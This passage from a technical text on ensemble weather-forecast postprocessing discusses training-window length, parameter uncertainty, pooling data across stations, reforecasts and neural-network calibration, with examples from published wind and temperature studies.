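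Leaving out blocks of a few weeks removes most of this problem, but the training data still include other weeks from the same unusual winter. Let τ² again be the variance of the average error between years. When a model fitted to three years forecasts a new year, the difference between that year's average error and the training average has variance τ²(1 + 1/3), or 1.33τ². With random splits, the test year also contributes to the training average, so the variance is only τ²(1 − 1/3), or 0.67τ². Leaving out one whole year and fitting to the other two gives 1.5τ², which is much closer to 1.33τ² but slightly pessimistic, because the final model will have three years of data.

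For wind, the years should run from summer to summer so that no winter is split between training and test data. The window length, distribution family and predictors should be chosen using only the training years. Otherwise, the left-out year has influenced the model it is supposed to test.

Three test years still give an imprecise comparison of two models. If a forecaster treats the yearly score differences as three independent values, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference extends 4.3 standard errors to either side, against about 2 for a large sample. Some years can also be harder to forecast than others. Primo and colleagues tested forecasts of gusts above 25 knots (13 m/s) in 2020 and again from July 2022 to June 2023. They warn against comparing the scores of the two periods directly, because such gusts were not equally frequent and the Brier score depends on how often the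 event occurs. Forecasters should therefore compare models on the same days.

### How long a sliding window should be

Many EMOS forecasts use only a small part of the archive. The forecaster refits EMOS every day to the latest few weeks of data so that the coefficients can follow the seasons and changes in the weather model.

Gneiting and colleagues tested every training window length from 19 to 62 days for their pressure forecasts, using the same 39 test days and pooling the stations of the Pacific Northwest. The CRPS, the log score and the errors of the predictive mean fell steeply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about constant up to 45 days, and then rose slowly, which they attributed to biases that vary with the season. Windows shorter than 30 days also gave distributions that were too narrow, so too few observations fell inside the two-thirds intervals. Gneiting and colleagues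 chose a 40-day window.

These are days with data, not calendar days. The ensemble ran on only 102 days in almost six months, so the last 40-day window stretched from 15 April to 28 June. The experiment also suggests that pooling stations added little information. Nineteen days provided about 3,000 cases. If these had been independent, estimation error would have raised the CRPS by only about 0.1%. But the steep improvement up to 30 days suggests that the effective sample size was much smaller.

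A simple calculation shows how sampling error and seasonal change determine the best length. Let the bias follow an annual cycle with amplitude A, and let the forecaster estimate it by the average error over the last w days. The estimate lags about w/2 days behind the true bias. For windows much shorter than a year, its mean squared error is roughly

κσ²/w + ½A²(πw/365)², with κ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

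The first term is sampling error and the second comes from the lag. For temperature errors with σ = 2 degrees, A = 1 degree and ρ = 0.3, the sum is smallest at w = 46 days, where it is 0.24. The sum is 17% higher at 30 days and 7% higher at 60, so the choice of window matters little within that range. If A is half a degree, the best window grows to 74 days.

The calculation broadly agrees with published experiments. For temperature, *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) compared windows of 15 to 50 days and found 25 best for a model that links neighbouring stations. For wind speed, whose errors vary less with the season, Scheuerer and Möller found about 70 days best. Their mean CRPS at noon with truncated logistic distributions was 0.685 m/s for 30 days, 0.676 for 60 and 70 days, and 0.677 for 80. *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts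 for power generation* (2021) chose 51 days after testing every length from 20 to 60.

Forecasts further ahead have larger and more persistent errors, which also favours longer training windows. *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) used windows of 40 days for one-day forecasts, 60 for two-day, 100 for five-day and 200 for ten-day forecasts.

In *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022), the best training window for wind speed was 365 days. A full-year window does not adapt to the seasons, so in those data a stable estimate mattered more than a seasonal one. The same study used 1,816 days, almost five years, for precipitation, because the many dry days provide little information about the distribution of rainfall amounts.

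Short training windows are still common where no long archive exists. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) corrected forecasts from ECMWF's machine-learning model with a rolling 30-day window. The data covered less than five months, and the first month served only for training.

### Using the same season of earlier years

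A correction fitted to an archive of several years can follow the seasons without discarding most of the data. In the temperature example above, fitting a constant bias and an annual sine wave to three years of data could give a mean squared error of about 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the best sliding window. The advantage disappears if a model upgrade after those three years shifts the bias by about half a degree.

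Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested this trade-off with ECMWF temperature forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead. They chose 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, in the Alpine foreland and in the mountains. Every station had its own normal EMOS model with four coefficients, which they fitted in four ways:

- The sliding window used the latest 40 days.
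- The regularised window used the same 40 days but took only one optimisation step from the previous day's coefficients, as Scheuerer had done for rainfall.
- "Sliding-window plus" added the 81 days centred on the same calendar date in each earlier year, which gave more than 300 cases from a four-year archive.
- The smooth model used all four years at once and let every coefficient vary gradually over the year.

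With m as the ensemble mean, s as its standard deviation and t as the day of the year, the smooth model is

μ = β₀ + f₀(t) + (β₁ + f₁(t))m, ln σ = γ₀ + g₀(t) + (γ₁ + g₁(t))s.

The functions f and g are cyclic splines, smooth curves whose ends meet at the turn of the year. A penalty on their roughness keeps them from following random fluctuations. *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework* (2019) uses the same construction for wind.

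The coefficients from the sliding window fluctuated, especially those for the spread, and differed greatly from one year to the next. The two methods that used several years gave much steadier coefficients and improved the CRPS by about 3–5% in the median. The reduction in the coefficients' sampling error could alone explain a gain of this size. For four coefficients, the formula in the section on estimation theory gives a loss of 3.4% with 40 independent days and 0.4% with 320.

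Lang and colleagues also tested the effect of a change in the weather model. In March 2016, ECMWF refined the grid of its ensemble, which altered the height of the model's terrain. In one experiment, all the multi-year training data for the smooth model came from before the change and all the test data from after it. The multi-year methods still beat the sliding window in the plains and the foreland, but not in the mountains. Temperature typically falls by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height, so raising or lowering the model terrain by only 70 to 80 metres can shift the bias by half a degree. When the training data included some forecasts from the new version, the multi-year methods beat the sliding window in the mountains again.

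The regularised window improved forecasts only slightly in the plains and foreland and made them worse in the mountains. Its coefficients sometimes adapted too slowly when the seasons changed. Scheuerer's better result was for rainfall with all German gauges pooled, so neither result necessarily applies to wind at a single station.

Lang and colleagues conclude that a sliding window may be good enough with less than a year of data, and that multi-year methods are better once a longer archive exists. They fitted all four methods by maximum likelihood, so the choice of score probably matters little for this comparison. The experiment covered only temperature, which is a more important limitation for wind forecasts, and it did not test archives of two or three years.

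### What additional years add

How much additional training years help depends on whether the model can use them. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) trained several methods on either 2015 alone or the nine years from 2007 to 2015, and tested them on temperatures in 2016. The raw ensemble had a mean CRPS of 1.16.

| Method | CRPS after one training year | CRPS after nine training years |
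|---|---|---|
| EMOS, one model for all stations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, one model per station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EMOS per station, many predictors, fitted by boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest per station | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Neural network with station information | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Extending the training data from one year to nine did not improve the simple EMOS model fitted at each station. With four coefficients and 365 independent days, estimation error adds only about 0.4% to the CRPS, so more data could barely reduce it. The longer record did help when the model used it to follow the seasons. Training on days around the same calendar date in all earlier years lowered the CRPS from 0.90 to 0.88. The more flexible methods gained more. The quantile regression forest, which builds its forecasts from past observations on similar days, improved most, partly because it cannot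 forecast values outside the range of its training data.

Primo and colleagues compared wind gust forecasts from neural networks trained on archives of different lengths. To forecast 2020, they trained on data since either December 2010 or March 2017, when the German weather service changed how it sets the starting conditions of its model. To forecast July 2022 to June 2023, they trained on data since either March 2017 or February 2021, when the service replaced that model. The longer archives gave slightly better forecasts of gusts above 25 knots in both tests, despite the model changes. In the first hours of the forecast, recent wind observations made more difference than extra years of data.

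The networks had an extra predictor for each major model version, set to 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so they could learn a shift in the errors without discarding the older data. The weather service's own regression method also counted cases from the new model twice. An EMOS model can use both methods. Including a version indicator in the formula for the location adds one coefficient, which can be estimated reasonably well from a few months of data from the new version if the change mainly affects the bias.

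These experiments measured average scores or the probability of fairly common gusts, so they do not show how many years of training data a forecaster needs to forecast the rarest winds.

### Why exact-looking estimates make forecasts overconfident

Most forecasters treat the estimated coefficients as exact when they compute the predictive distribution. This distribution includes the uncertainty of the weather but not that of the coefficients, so it is too narrow on average.

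The effect has an exact solution for n independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let x̄ be the sample mean and s the usual sample standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator. A new observation y differs from x̄ both because y varies and because x̄ is not exactly μ. The difference y − x̄ is therefore normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² is independent of it and has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard deviation gives

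(y − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)),

which by definition has a Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The correct predictive distribution is therefore a Student's t centred at x̄ with scale s√(1 + 1/n), instead of a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

With 20 cases, the usual 90% interval, x̄ ± 1.645s, contains a new observation only 87.5% of the time. The corrected interval is x̄ ± 1.77s. The error is much larger in the tail. The normal forecast assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to values above x̄ + 3.09s, but such values occur about 3.5 times as often. The correct 1-in-1,000 threshold is x̄ + 3.67s.

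| Independent cases | Actual coverage of the nominal 90% interval | Actual frequency of the "1 in 1,000" event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.5% | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 89.2% | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 270 | 89.8% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 1,095 | 90.0% | 1.0 in 1,000 |

These figures are averages over all possible training samples, and they assume that the weather is normally distributed. No such exact result is available for a CRPS fit. However, minimum CRPS estimates of a normal model vary slightly more than x̄ and s, so treating them as exact causes the same kind of overconfidence.

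In a regression, the uncertainty also depends on the day's forecast. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, give the result for an ordinary linear regression on the ensemble mean. If ĉ² is the estimated error variance and m* is today's ensemble mean, the predictive distribution is a Student's t with n − 2 degrees of freedom and squared scale

ĉ² [ 1 + 1/n + (m* − m̄)²/Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ],

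where m̄ is the average of the past ensemble means mᵢ. The last term grows as today's forecast moves away from the typical training day. If the ensemble mean is four standard deviations above average, as it may be before a severe storm, the scale should be 13% larger than ĉ with 60 training days and 3% larger with 270. A forecast that treats the coefficients as exact is therefore most overconfident on unusual days.

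### Bootstrap and Bayesian corrections

No comparable formula exists for an EMOS model whose variance depends on the ensemble spread. Siegert and colleagues propose a bootstrap instead:

1. Draw n pairs of forecast and observation from the archive at random, with replacement.
2. Fit the EMOS model to this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Insert today's ensemble into each fitted model and average the resulting distributions with equal weights.

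The average is a mixture of normal distributions. Its variance is the mean of the component variances plus the variance of the component means, and its tails are heavier than those of a single normal distribution. Siegert and colleagues used maximum likelihood in step 2, but minimum CRPS estimation would work in the same way.

A test of the correction used 8,879 daily forecasts of temperature two days ahead near New York, with sliding training windows of different lengths. The correction improved both the CRPS and the log score, even with hundreds of training days. The best window was 60 days for the CRPS and 400 days for the log score without the correction, and 50 days for both with it. Uncorrected forecasts from short windows apparently had worse log scores because their tails were too light. The correction also made the PIT histogram flatter, although the corrected forecasts were slightly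 too wide.

For the CRPS, the choice of window mattered much more than the correction, in line with its low sensitivity to the tails.

Siegert and colleagues also applied the Student's t formula to forecasts of annual mean temperature with 25 training years, which raised the coverage of the 90% intervals from 81% to 89%. If the 25 years were independent, the uncorrected intervals should have covered about 87%, so uncertainty in the two regression coefficients does not fully explain the 81%. The correction made no difference on average to seasonal forecasts of European temperature. Siegert and colleagues found no case in which it made the forecasts worse on average.

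Resampling single days at random ignores persistence and so understates the uncertainty of the coefficients. Resampling blocks of one or two weeks preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring days. Resampling whole years would also preserve seasonal anomalies, but three years allow only ten different combinations, three of which are a single year repeated three times.

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for the coefficients, update it with the archive and average the forecasts over the updated distribution. For the normal sample above, the standard prior, which is flat in μ and ln σ, gives the same Student's t distribution. An informative prior can reduce the uncertainty in the coefficients. In the section on estimation theory, the coefficient linking the forecast's spread to the ensemble's spread had a standard error of 0.34 with 60 independent days. If experience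 with an earlier model version suggests a prior for this coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.3, combining it with the data reduces the uncertainty to about 0.22. The prior can also mislead if the new version behaves differently.

Bayesian updating normally requires a likelihood, which the CRPS does not provide. Giummolè and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with minus the total of a proper score. The score then needs rescaling. Otherwise, expressing wind speeds in knots instead of metres per second would make the coefficients look more certain, because it nearly doubles the total CRPS. A suitable scaling makes the uncertainty agree with the sandwich formula.

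The Student's t formula, the day-by-day bootstrap and a simple Bayesian model all assume that next winter will resemble the training winters apart from independent daily errors. If the average error varies between winters with variance τ², the predictive variance should increase by τ²(1 + 1/3) after three winters. In the wind example with τ = 0.3 m/s and σ = 2 m/s, this adds only 3% to the variance. But τ is hard to estimate because the archive contains only three winter averages.

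## Borrowing data from other places and from reforecasts

If one station has too few independent cases, a forecaster can add cases from other stations or run the current weather model on past dates. The added cases help if the ensemble makes similar errors in them and those errors are largely independent of the ones already in the archive.

### Regional, local and semi-local fits

A regional fit pools the data from all stations and estimates one set of coefficients for them. It works with a short archive and can also correct forecasts for places without observations, but it assumes that the ensemble has the same faults everywhere. A local fit uses only the station's own record. It can correct a bias due to a nearby hill or coast, but it gains only one case a day. A semi-local fit pools data from stations that resemble one another.

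In *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, Lerch and Baran tested all three on 18-hour wind forecasts from a 52-member ensemble at 1,738 stations in Europe and North Africa. The archive covered only 161 days, and they trained truncated normal models on the latest 80. Their clustering method works as follows:

1. For each station, collect the observed wind speeds and the errors of the ensemble mean over the last 80 days.
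2. Summarise each of these two samples by 12 evenly spaced quantiles. Every station then has 24 numbers, called features.
3. Group the stations by k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each station to the centre with the most similar features, moves each centre to the average of its stations, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
4. Pool the data within each cluster and find the coefficients that minimise the mean CRPS.
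5. Apply these coefficients to each station's own ensemble, and start again the next day.

With k = 70, a cluster has about 25 stations on average. Lerch and Baran tried a second semi-local method, which trains each station's model on data from that station and a few others. The table compares models with four coefficients. The intervals in the last column should contain 96.2% of the observations.

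| Training data | Cases per fit | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ensemble) | – | 1.058 | 67.1% |
| All stations | 139,000 | 0.957 | 90.3% |
| The station alone | 80 | 0.790 | 88.7% |
| Cluster with similar winds | 2,000 | 0.836 | 89.8% |
| Cluster with similar forecast errors | 2,000 | 0.789 | 89.9% |
| Cluster with similar winds and errors | 2,000 | 0.782 | 89.7% |
| The station and its two nearest neighbours | 240 | 0.873 | 90.2% |
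| The station and the two most similar in winds and errors | 240 | 0.766 | 89.9% |

Data from similar stations helped more than data from nearby ones. Adding the two most similar stations to the local training set improved the CRPS by 3%, while adding the two nearest made it about 10% worse. Including the stations' coordinates among the clustering features also made the forecasts worse. Forecasts for a sheltered valley and an exposed ridge a few kilometres apart can have opposite wind biases.

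The large gap between the regional fit and the others is convincing, but there is more doubt about the small gap between the local fit and the best clusters. The local fits sometimes failed, and Lerch and Baran replaced about 0.1% of the estimates with earlier ones. They also chose the number of clusters after looking at scores from the test period, which slightly favours the semi-local methods. The scores improved up to about 100 clusters, though only slightly beyond 40 to 70, and then worsened as the clusters became too small.

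Semi-local fitting helps most when the archive is very short. In *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts*, Baran, Leutbecher and colleagues (2018) used 200 clusters to correct ECMWF temperature forecasts for about 4,500 stations around the world in summer 2016. They also scored the 98% quantile, the temperature with a 2% forecast chance of being exceeded. The penalty is 0.98 per degree when the observation is above this value and 0.02 per degree when it is below.

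| Fit and training window | Cases per fit | CRPS, day 1 | CRPS, day 5 | Score of 98% quantile, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 10 days | 10 | 0.925 | 1.205 | 0.140 |
| Semi-local, 10 days | 225 | 0.894 | 1.142 | 0.107 |
| Local, 30 days | 30 | 0.851 | 1.099 | 0.102 |
| Semi-local, 30 days | 600 | 0.869 | 1.102 | 0.098 |

With 30 days of data, the local fit had the better CRPS on day 1 and practically the same on day 5. But on day 5 its 98% quantiles scored 4% worse and its 2% quantiles 7% worse. Thirty cases were apparently enough to correct a station's bias but too few to estimate the tails.

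A forecaster can also remove known differences between stations before pooling their data. Baran and colleagues adjusted each forecast by 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height difference between the station and the model's terrain. This improved the semi-local forecasts, because a shared intercept cannot correct for each station's own height difference.

### Why 100 stations are not 100 cases

A front that arrives three hours early causes similar errors at every station in its path. Suppose that the errors at m stations have the same variance on a given day, and that any two of them have correlation r. Their average is then as precise as the average of

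m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent errors. For 100 stations and r = 0.3, this is 3.3. More stations would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/r. Pooling does more for the estimated spread. If the errors are normal, their squares have correlation r² = 0.09, so the 100 stations are worth about ten independent cases.

Persistence reduces the number of independent cases further. If errors on successive days also have a correlation of 0.3, a 40-day window with 100 stations contains 4,000 pairs of forecast and observation, but only about 70 independent cases for the common bias and 340 for the spread. Standard errors that treat all 4,000 pairs as independent are far too small. A simple improvement is to sum the score gradients over all stations for each day and compute J in the sandwich formula from these daily sums. A bootstrap should resample whole days, or blocks of days if errors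 persist.

The correlation between stations usually falls with distance, so a cluster spread over a continent contains more information than the same number of neighbours. In 2008 Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, used this fact to correct rainfall forecasts on a 32-km grid over the United States. They list four conditions for borrowing data from another grid point:

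- The observations have a similar distribution.
- The forecasts have a similar distribution.
- Forecasts and observations are related in a similar way.
- The errors are independent of those at the original point.

They had too few forecasts to check the second and third conditions reliably, so they chose ten points within about 800 km that had a similar rainfall climate. They excluded points less than about 110 km from the original point or from one another.

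The method was logistic regression, which gives the probability of exceeding one fixed amount of rain. When it was fitted to only the 266 cases from each grid point, the map of the probability of more than 10 mm was patchy, although the ensemble-mean forecast was smooth. In western Nebraska, for example, the probability dropped to nearly zero for no apparent reason. With 11 times as many cases, the map became much smoother.

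### Pooling some coefficients and penalising others

A short calculation shows when a station's own data are preferable to pooled data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily errors, n the effective number of days, and η the standard deviation of the true biases across stations. The mean squared error of a local bias estimate is σ²/n. A regional estimate from many stations has a mean squared error of about η² + rσ²/n, because it ignores the differences between stations but averages out the part of the error that they don't share. The local estimate is therefore better if

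η² > (1 − r)σ²/n.

With σ = 2 m/s and correlations of 0.3 in both space and time, the local estimate from a 40-day window is better if station biases differ by more than about 0.36 m/s. With three winters of data, this threshold falls to 0.14 m/s.

A compromise does better than either. It starts from the regional estimate and moves a fraction

w = η² / (η² + (1 − r)σ²/n)

of the way towards the local one. For η = 0.5 m/s and a 40-day window, w is 0.66. Apart from the error that all stations share, the mean squared error is then 0.09, against 0.13 for the local fit and 0.25 for the regional one. With three winters, w rises to 0.93, so the other stations add little to the estimate of the bias.

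Pooled data are more useful for coefficients that are hard to estimate from one station's data, such as the one linking forecast uncertainty to ensemble spread. A forecaster can therefore estimate the intercept from local data and the effect of the spread from regional data. Scheuerer and Möller's model for German winds follows the same principle, with three numbers per station and the rest shared.

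A penalty can make this choice for every coefficient at once. The forecaster minimises

mean CRPS + λ Σ (θⱼ − θⱼ,reg)²,

where θⱼ are the station's coefficients and θⱼ,reg the regional ones. If the predictors are on comparable scales, coefficients that hardly affect the CRPS stay close to their regional values, while the data can pull the others away. A large λ gives the regional fit and λ = 0 the local one. The forecaster can choose λ by testing on years left out of the fit.

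Boosting is another way to restrain a model with many coefficients. It starts with every coefficient at zero and, at each step, slightly changes the coefficient of the predictor most closely related to the remaining errors. Stopping early leaves the coefficients of less useful predictors at zero. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch used boosting for local temperature models that could draw on the mean and spread of 18 weather variables.

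An unregularised linear model of this kind has 74 coefficients per station. Estimating them raises the CRPS by about 7% with one year of independent days and by less than 1% with nine years, according to the first-order formula in the section on estimation theory. Boosting avoids part of this increase, though the boosted model also improved with the longer archive.

Some extra coefficients improve the forecast too little to be worth restraining. Lerch and Baran compared their four-coefficient model with an 11-coefficient model that weighted different groups of ensemble members separately. With the best clusters, the mean CRPS was 0.782 m/s for the four-coefficient model and 0.781 m/s for the 11-coefficient model. With the regional fit, the values were 0.957 and 0.955 m/s, respectively.

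### Reforecasts

Reforecasts provide more training cases from the forecaster's own station. To make one, a weather centre runs the current version of its model from the weather on a past date, usually taken from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather with one fixed method. Observations to compare with the forecast already exist, so each run gives another pair of forecast and observation.

ECMWF made an early set of reforecasts with the model version it used in late 2005. The set contained one 15-member forecast a week from 1 September to 1 December in each year from 1982 to 2001. The US centre already had daily reforecasts from 1979 onwards, made with a coarser 1998 version of its Global Forecast System (GFS). In *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part I*, Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker used both sets to fit local EMOS models by minimising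 the CRPS, and corrected temperature forecasts at 439 North American stations with them.

The training data for each date came from the five weeks around it in all the other years, which gave about 100 cases. Hagedorn (2008) explains in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts* that such a window is a compromise between having many cases and staying close to the climate of the forecast date. After correction, an ECMWF forecast for four to five days ahead was as skilful as an uncorrected forecast for one day ahead. Removing the average bias accounted for between 60% and 80% of the improvement.

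Hagedorn and colleagues then compared the reforecasts with a training window of the latest 30 days. For short lead times the two gave equally good ECMWF forecasts, but further ahead the reforecasts were better. They suggest three reasons:

- For a ten-day forecast, the newest usable training case is already ten days old.
- Bias makes up a smaller part of the error, falling from 54% at half a day to 28% at ten days, so estimating it to a given accuracy takes more cases.
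- Errors become more persistent. Their correlation from one day to the next rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, which reduces 30 days to about 20 independent cases at short lead times and ten at long ones.

Weekly reforecasts largely avoid the problem of persistence, and they also cover many seasons. In the earlier example, wind errors had a standard deviation of 2 m/s from day to day and 0.3 m/s between winters, and three winters of daily data (270 cases) gave a standard error of 0.24 m/s for the bias. For 100 independent reforecasts from 20 winters, the variance of the estimated bias is 0.3²/20 + 2²/100 = 0.0445, so the standard error is 0.21 m/s, slightly smaller than with the 270 daily cases.

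The gain from reforecasts is larger for heavy rain. Hamill and colleagues made the same comparison for 12-hour rainfall in autumn 2005, adding data from ten other grid points to both training sets. For amounts above 1 mm, training on the latest 30 days was nearly as good as training on 20 years of weekly reforecasts. For amounts above 10 mm, a two-day forecast trained on reforecasts was as skilful as a half-day forecast trained on the latest 30 days. Data from other places did not make up for the lack of other years, probably because a single month rarely contains enough heavy rain anywhere in a region.

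Twenty years of weekly reforecasts contain about 1,040 dates, slightly fewer than three years of daily forecasts. A wind speed that occurs on one day in a hundred therefore appears about ten times in either archive, but in the reforecasts the ten cases almost certainly come from different storms. Daily reforecasts would contain more of these cases, but the extra dates improve average skill less than their number suggests. Replacing 20 years of weekly GFS reforecasts with 25 years of daily ones improved the temperature forecasts slightly but consistently.

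### What reforecasts cost

Reforecasts take a great deal of computing time, which a centre could otherwise use for a finer grid or more members. The centre also has to repeat them when an upgrade changes the model's errors. Centres therefore limit the number of members and dates. Hamill and colleagues mention unpublished results suggesting that five members provide much of the benefit. For version 12 of its global ensemble, the US weather service made about 20 years of reforecasts, with five members on most days and 11 once a week.

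A small ensemble estimates the mean quite well but the spread poorly. With m members, the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation has a sampling error of about 1/√(2(m − 1)), which is 0.22 for 11 members and 0.07 for 101. Suppose the logarithm of the true spread varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3. Noise in the 11-member spread then weakens its apparent link with the forecast error and reduces the fitted coefficient to about 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.22²) = 65% of its value for a very large ensemble. With 101 members, the coefficient would be about 95% of that value.

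Coefficients fitted to ECMWF's 11-member sub-seasonal reforecasts would make the 101-member live forecast respond about a third too weakly to changes in the spread. Estimating the bias from the reforecasts and the effect of the spread from live forecasts avoids this error, but it leaves fewer cases for estimating the spread's effect.

Reforecasts may also start from different conditions than live forecasts. ECMWF's reforecasts for 1982 to 2001 started from a reanalysis that combined observations with the model by an older method than the live system used in 2005. Hagedorn and colleagues suspect that this gave the short-range reforecasts slightly different biases, and that it partly explains why, at short lead times, training on 30 recent days worked as well as training on the reforecasts. The long archive helped somewhat more with the GFS data, which came from one consistent system. Recent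 days may also benefit from similar soil moisture, which the regression did not include.

### Networks trained on all stations at once

A neural network can share data between stations without giving them all the same correction. It turns the predictors for one forecast into the parameters of a predictive distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the mean CRPS, as in an EMOS fit, but the link between predictors and parameters doesn't have to be a simple formula chosen in advance.

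Rasp and Lerch introduced this method for temperature forecasts at German stations. Their network learns two numbers for each station, called an embedding, together with the other weights. All stations share the rest of the network, and the two numbers tell it how to treat each station differently. Results after one year of training show what each component adds:

| Network | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|
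| Linear, temperature forecasts only | 1.01 |
| Linear, with station embeddings | 0.91 |
| Linear, with other weather variables and station location | 0.92 |
| Linear, with both | 0.88 |
| With both and a hidden layer, which allows nonlinear effects | 0.82 |

The linear network with embeddings scored almost as well as separate EMOS models for every station (0.90). Eight more years of training data improved the linear networks' scores by at most 0.01, much less than they improved the nonlinear network's. The full network was the best method at 66% of stations after one year of training and at 74% after nine. Local models tended to do better on the coast and offshore, especially with the shorter archive. Few other stations share the errors found there, so data from the rest of Germany help less.

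In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) compared several ways of dividing the same data. They used temperature forecasts from EUPPBench, a public postprocessing benchmark, for 122 stations in five European countries, with lead times from 6 to 120 hours. They trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. The intervals should again contain 96.2% of the observations.

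| Training data for each network | Cases | CRPS in training | CRPS in test | Coverage in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ensemble) | – | 1.175 | 1.198 | 69.6% |
| All stations and lead times, one year | 890,000 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 94.4% |
| All stations, one lead time, one year | 45,000 | 0.824 | 0.965 | 94.1% |
| One station, all lead times, one year | 7,300 | 0.891 | 0.957 | 93.6% |
| All stations and lead times, latest 40 days | 98,000 | 0.951 | 1.009 | 96.2% |

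The network trained on all the data did best, but the local networks were only 1% behind with less than a hundredth of the data each. They were also smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. The 40-day networks had 13 times as many cases as the local ones and still scored 5% worse, perhaps because those cases came from so few days. The networks for single lead times had the best training score and the largest gap between training and test scores, a sign that they had fitted noise.

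Baran and Baran (2022), in *A two-step machine learning approach to statistical post-processing of weather forecasts*, trained networks on the same short windows as EMOS by pooling lead times. They forecast wind speed at 100 metres for three Hungarian wind farms in steps of 15 minutes, using one network for all lead times up to 24 hours and another for 24 to 48 hours. This gives each network 96 cases per farm and day instead of one. They report better forecasts than EMOS. But if errors 15 minutes apart have a correlation of 0.95, the 96 cases estimate the average error only as precisely as two or three independent cases would.

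### Does a penalty on width help?

Baran and Mihalina also tried to make the forecasts sharper by adding 0.006 times the width of the 96.2% interval to the CRPS during training. They wanted to push the networks towards a better-placed mean and a smaller spread. The intervals of their five networks became 8–12% narrower, coverage fell by about two percentage points, and the CRPS on the test data improved by 0.03–2.6%.

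Most of the narrowing would occur even if the mean did not improve at all. For a normal distribution, the interval is 4.14σ wide, so the penalty is 0.025σ. If the true standard deviation is σ₀ and the mean is correct, the expected penalised score is lowest where

√(2/π) / √(1 + σ₀²/σ²) = 1/√π − 0.025,

which gives σ ≈ 0.92σ₀. The penalised score is therefore not proper. It rewards a forecast that is 8% too narrow, whose 96.2% interval contains only 94.2% of the observations. The expected CRPS rises by just 0.2%.

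The gain in CRPS probably has more to do with how the networks learn. In four of the five cases, the penalty also improved the CRPS on the training data. The unpenalised networks were trained to minimise that score, so their training must have stopped short of the minimum. Longer or better-tuned training might give the same improvement without making the forecasts too narrow.

For rare events, the loss of coverage matters more than a small gain in CRPS. In the best network, the share of observations outside the interval rose from 5.6% to 7.8%, when it should have been 3.8%.

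### Past dates and machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models make forecasts quickly, so running one on many past dates is an attractive way to lengthen its archive. But if the model was trained on the weather from those dates, its errors can be smaller than in live forecasts, and postprocessing fitted to these forecasts would produce distributions that are too narrow.

The networks of Baran and Mihalina illustrate how large such an effect can be, although they correct forecasts instead of making them. The networks trained on single lead times had a root mean squared error of 1.55 degrees in the training year and 1.81 degrees in the next, while the raw ensemble's error rose by only 1%. A spread set from the training-year errors would be about 14% too small.

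The effect may be much weaker in a weather model trained on decades of global data, but a forecaster can measure it by comparing the model's errors on dates inside and outside its training period. If the errors differ, it is safest to fit the spread only to dates outside that period, which may again leave only a few years of data.

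## Why rare events are poorly determined

A three-year archive has about 11 days with wind above the local 99th percentile, and these come from only five or six storms if each storm keeps the wind above that level for two days on average. Even if the days were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 3.3, so by chance one archive may hold 7 such days and another 15. Rarer winds may not appear in the three years at all. The chance of this is one in three for a speed that occurs on one day in a thousand, and about three in four for a speed reached once in ten years on average.

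A fitted EMOS model still gives a probability for these winds. The fit sets the location and scale mostly from ordinary days, and the tail comes from the assumed family of distributions. How far the model extrapolates depends on the day's forecast. Suppose that the predictive standard deviation is 2 m/s and wind becomes dangerous at 20 m/s. With a predictive mean of 18 m/s, the probability of dangerous wind is 16%. This probability depends on errors of a size common in the archive, provided that errors behave alike in strong and light winds. With a predictive mean of 14 m/s, the threshold lies three standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are normal, three years contain only one or two that large.

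### A small error in the spread

Suppose the errors are normal with a known mean, and the forecaster estimates their standard deviation σ by minimum CRPS from independent cases. The standard error of the estimate is then 7.9% of σ with 100 cases and 2.5% with 1,000, by the efficiency calculation in the section on estimation theory. The table shows the forecast probability of exceeding a threshold if the estimate of σ is one standard error too low or too high.

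| Threshold above the mean | True probability | Range with 100 cases | Range with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% | 13.9–17.7% | 15.3–16.5% |
| 2σ | 2.28% | 1.50–3.19% | 2.01–2.55% |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 0.056–0.27% | 0.105–0.17% |
| 4σ | 0.0032% | 0.0007–0.010% | 0.0020–0.0048% |

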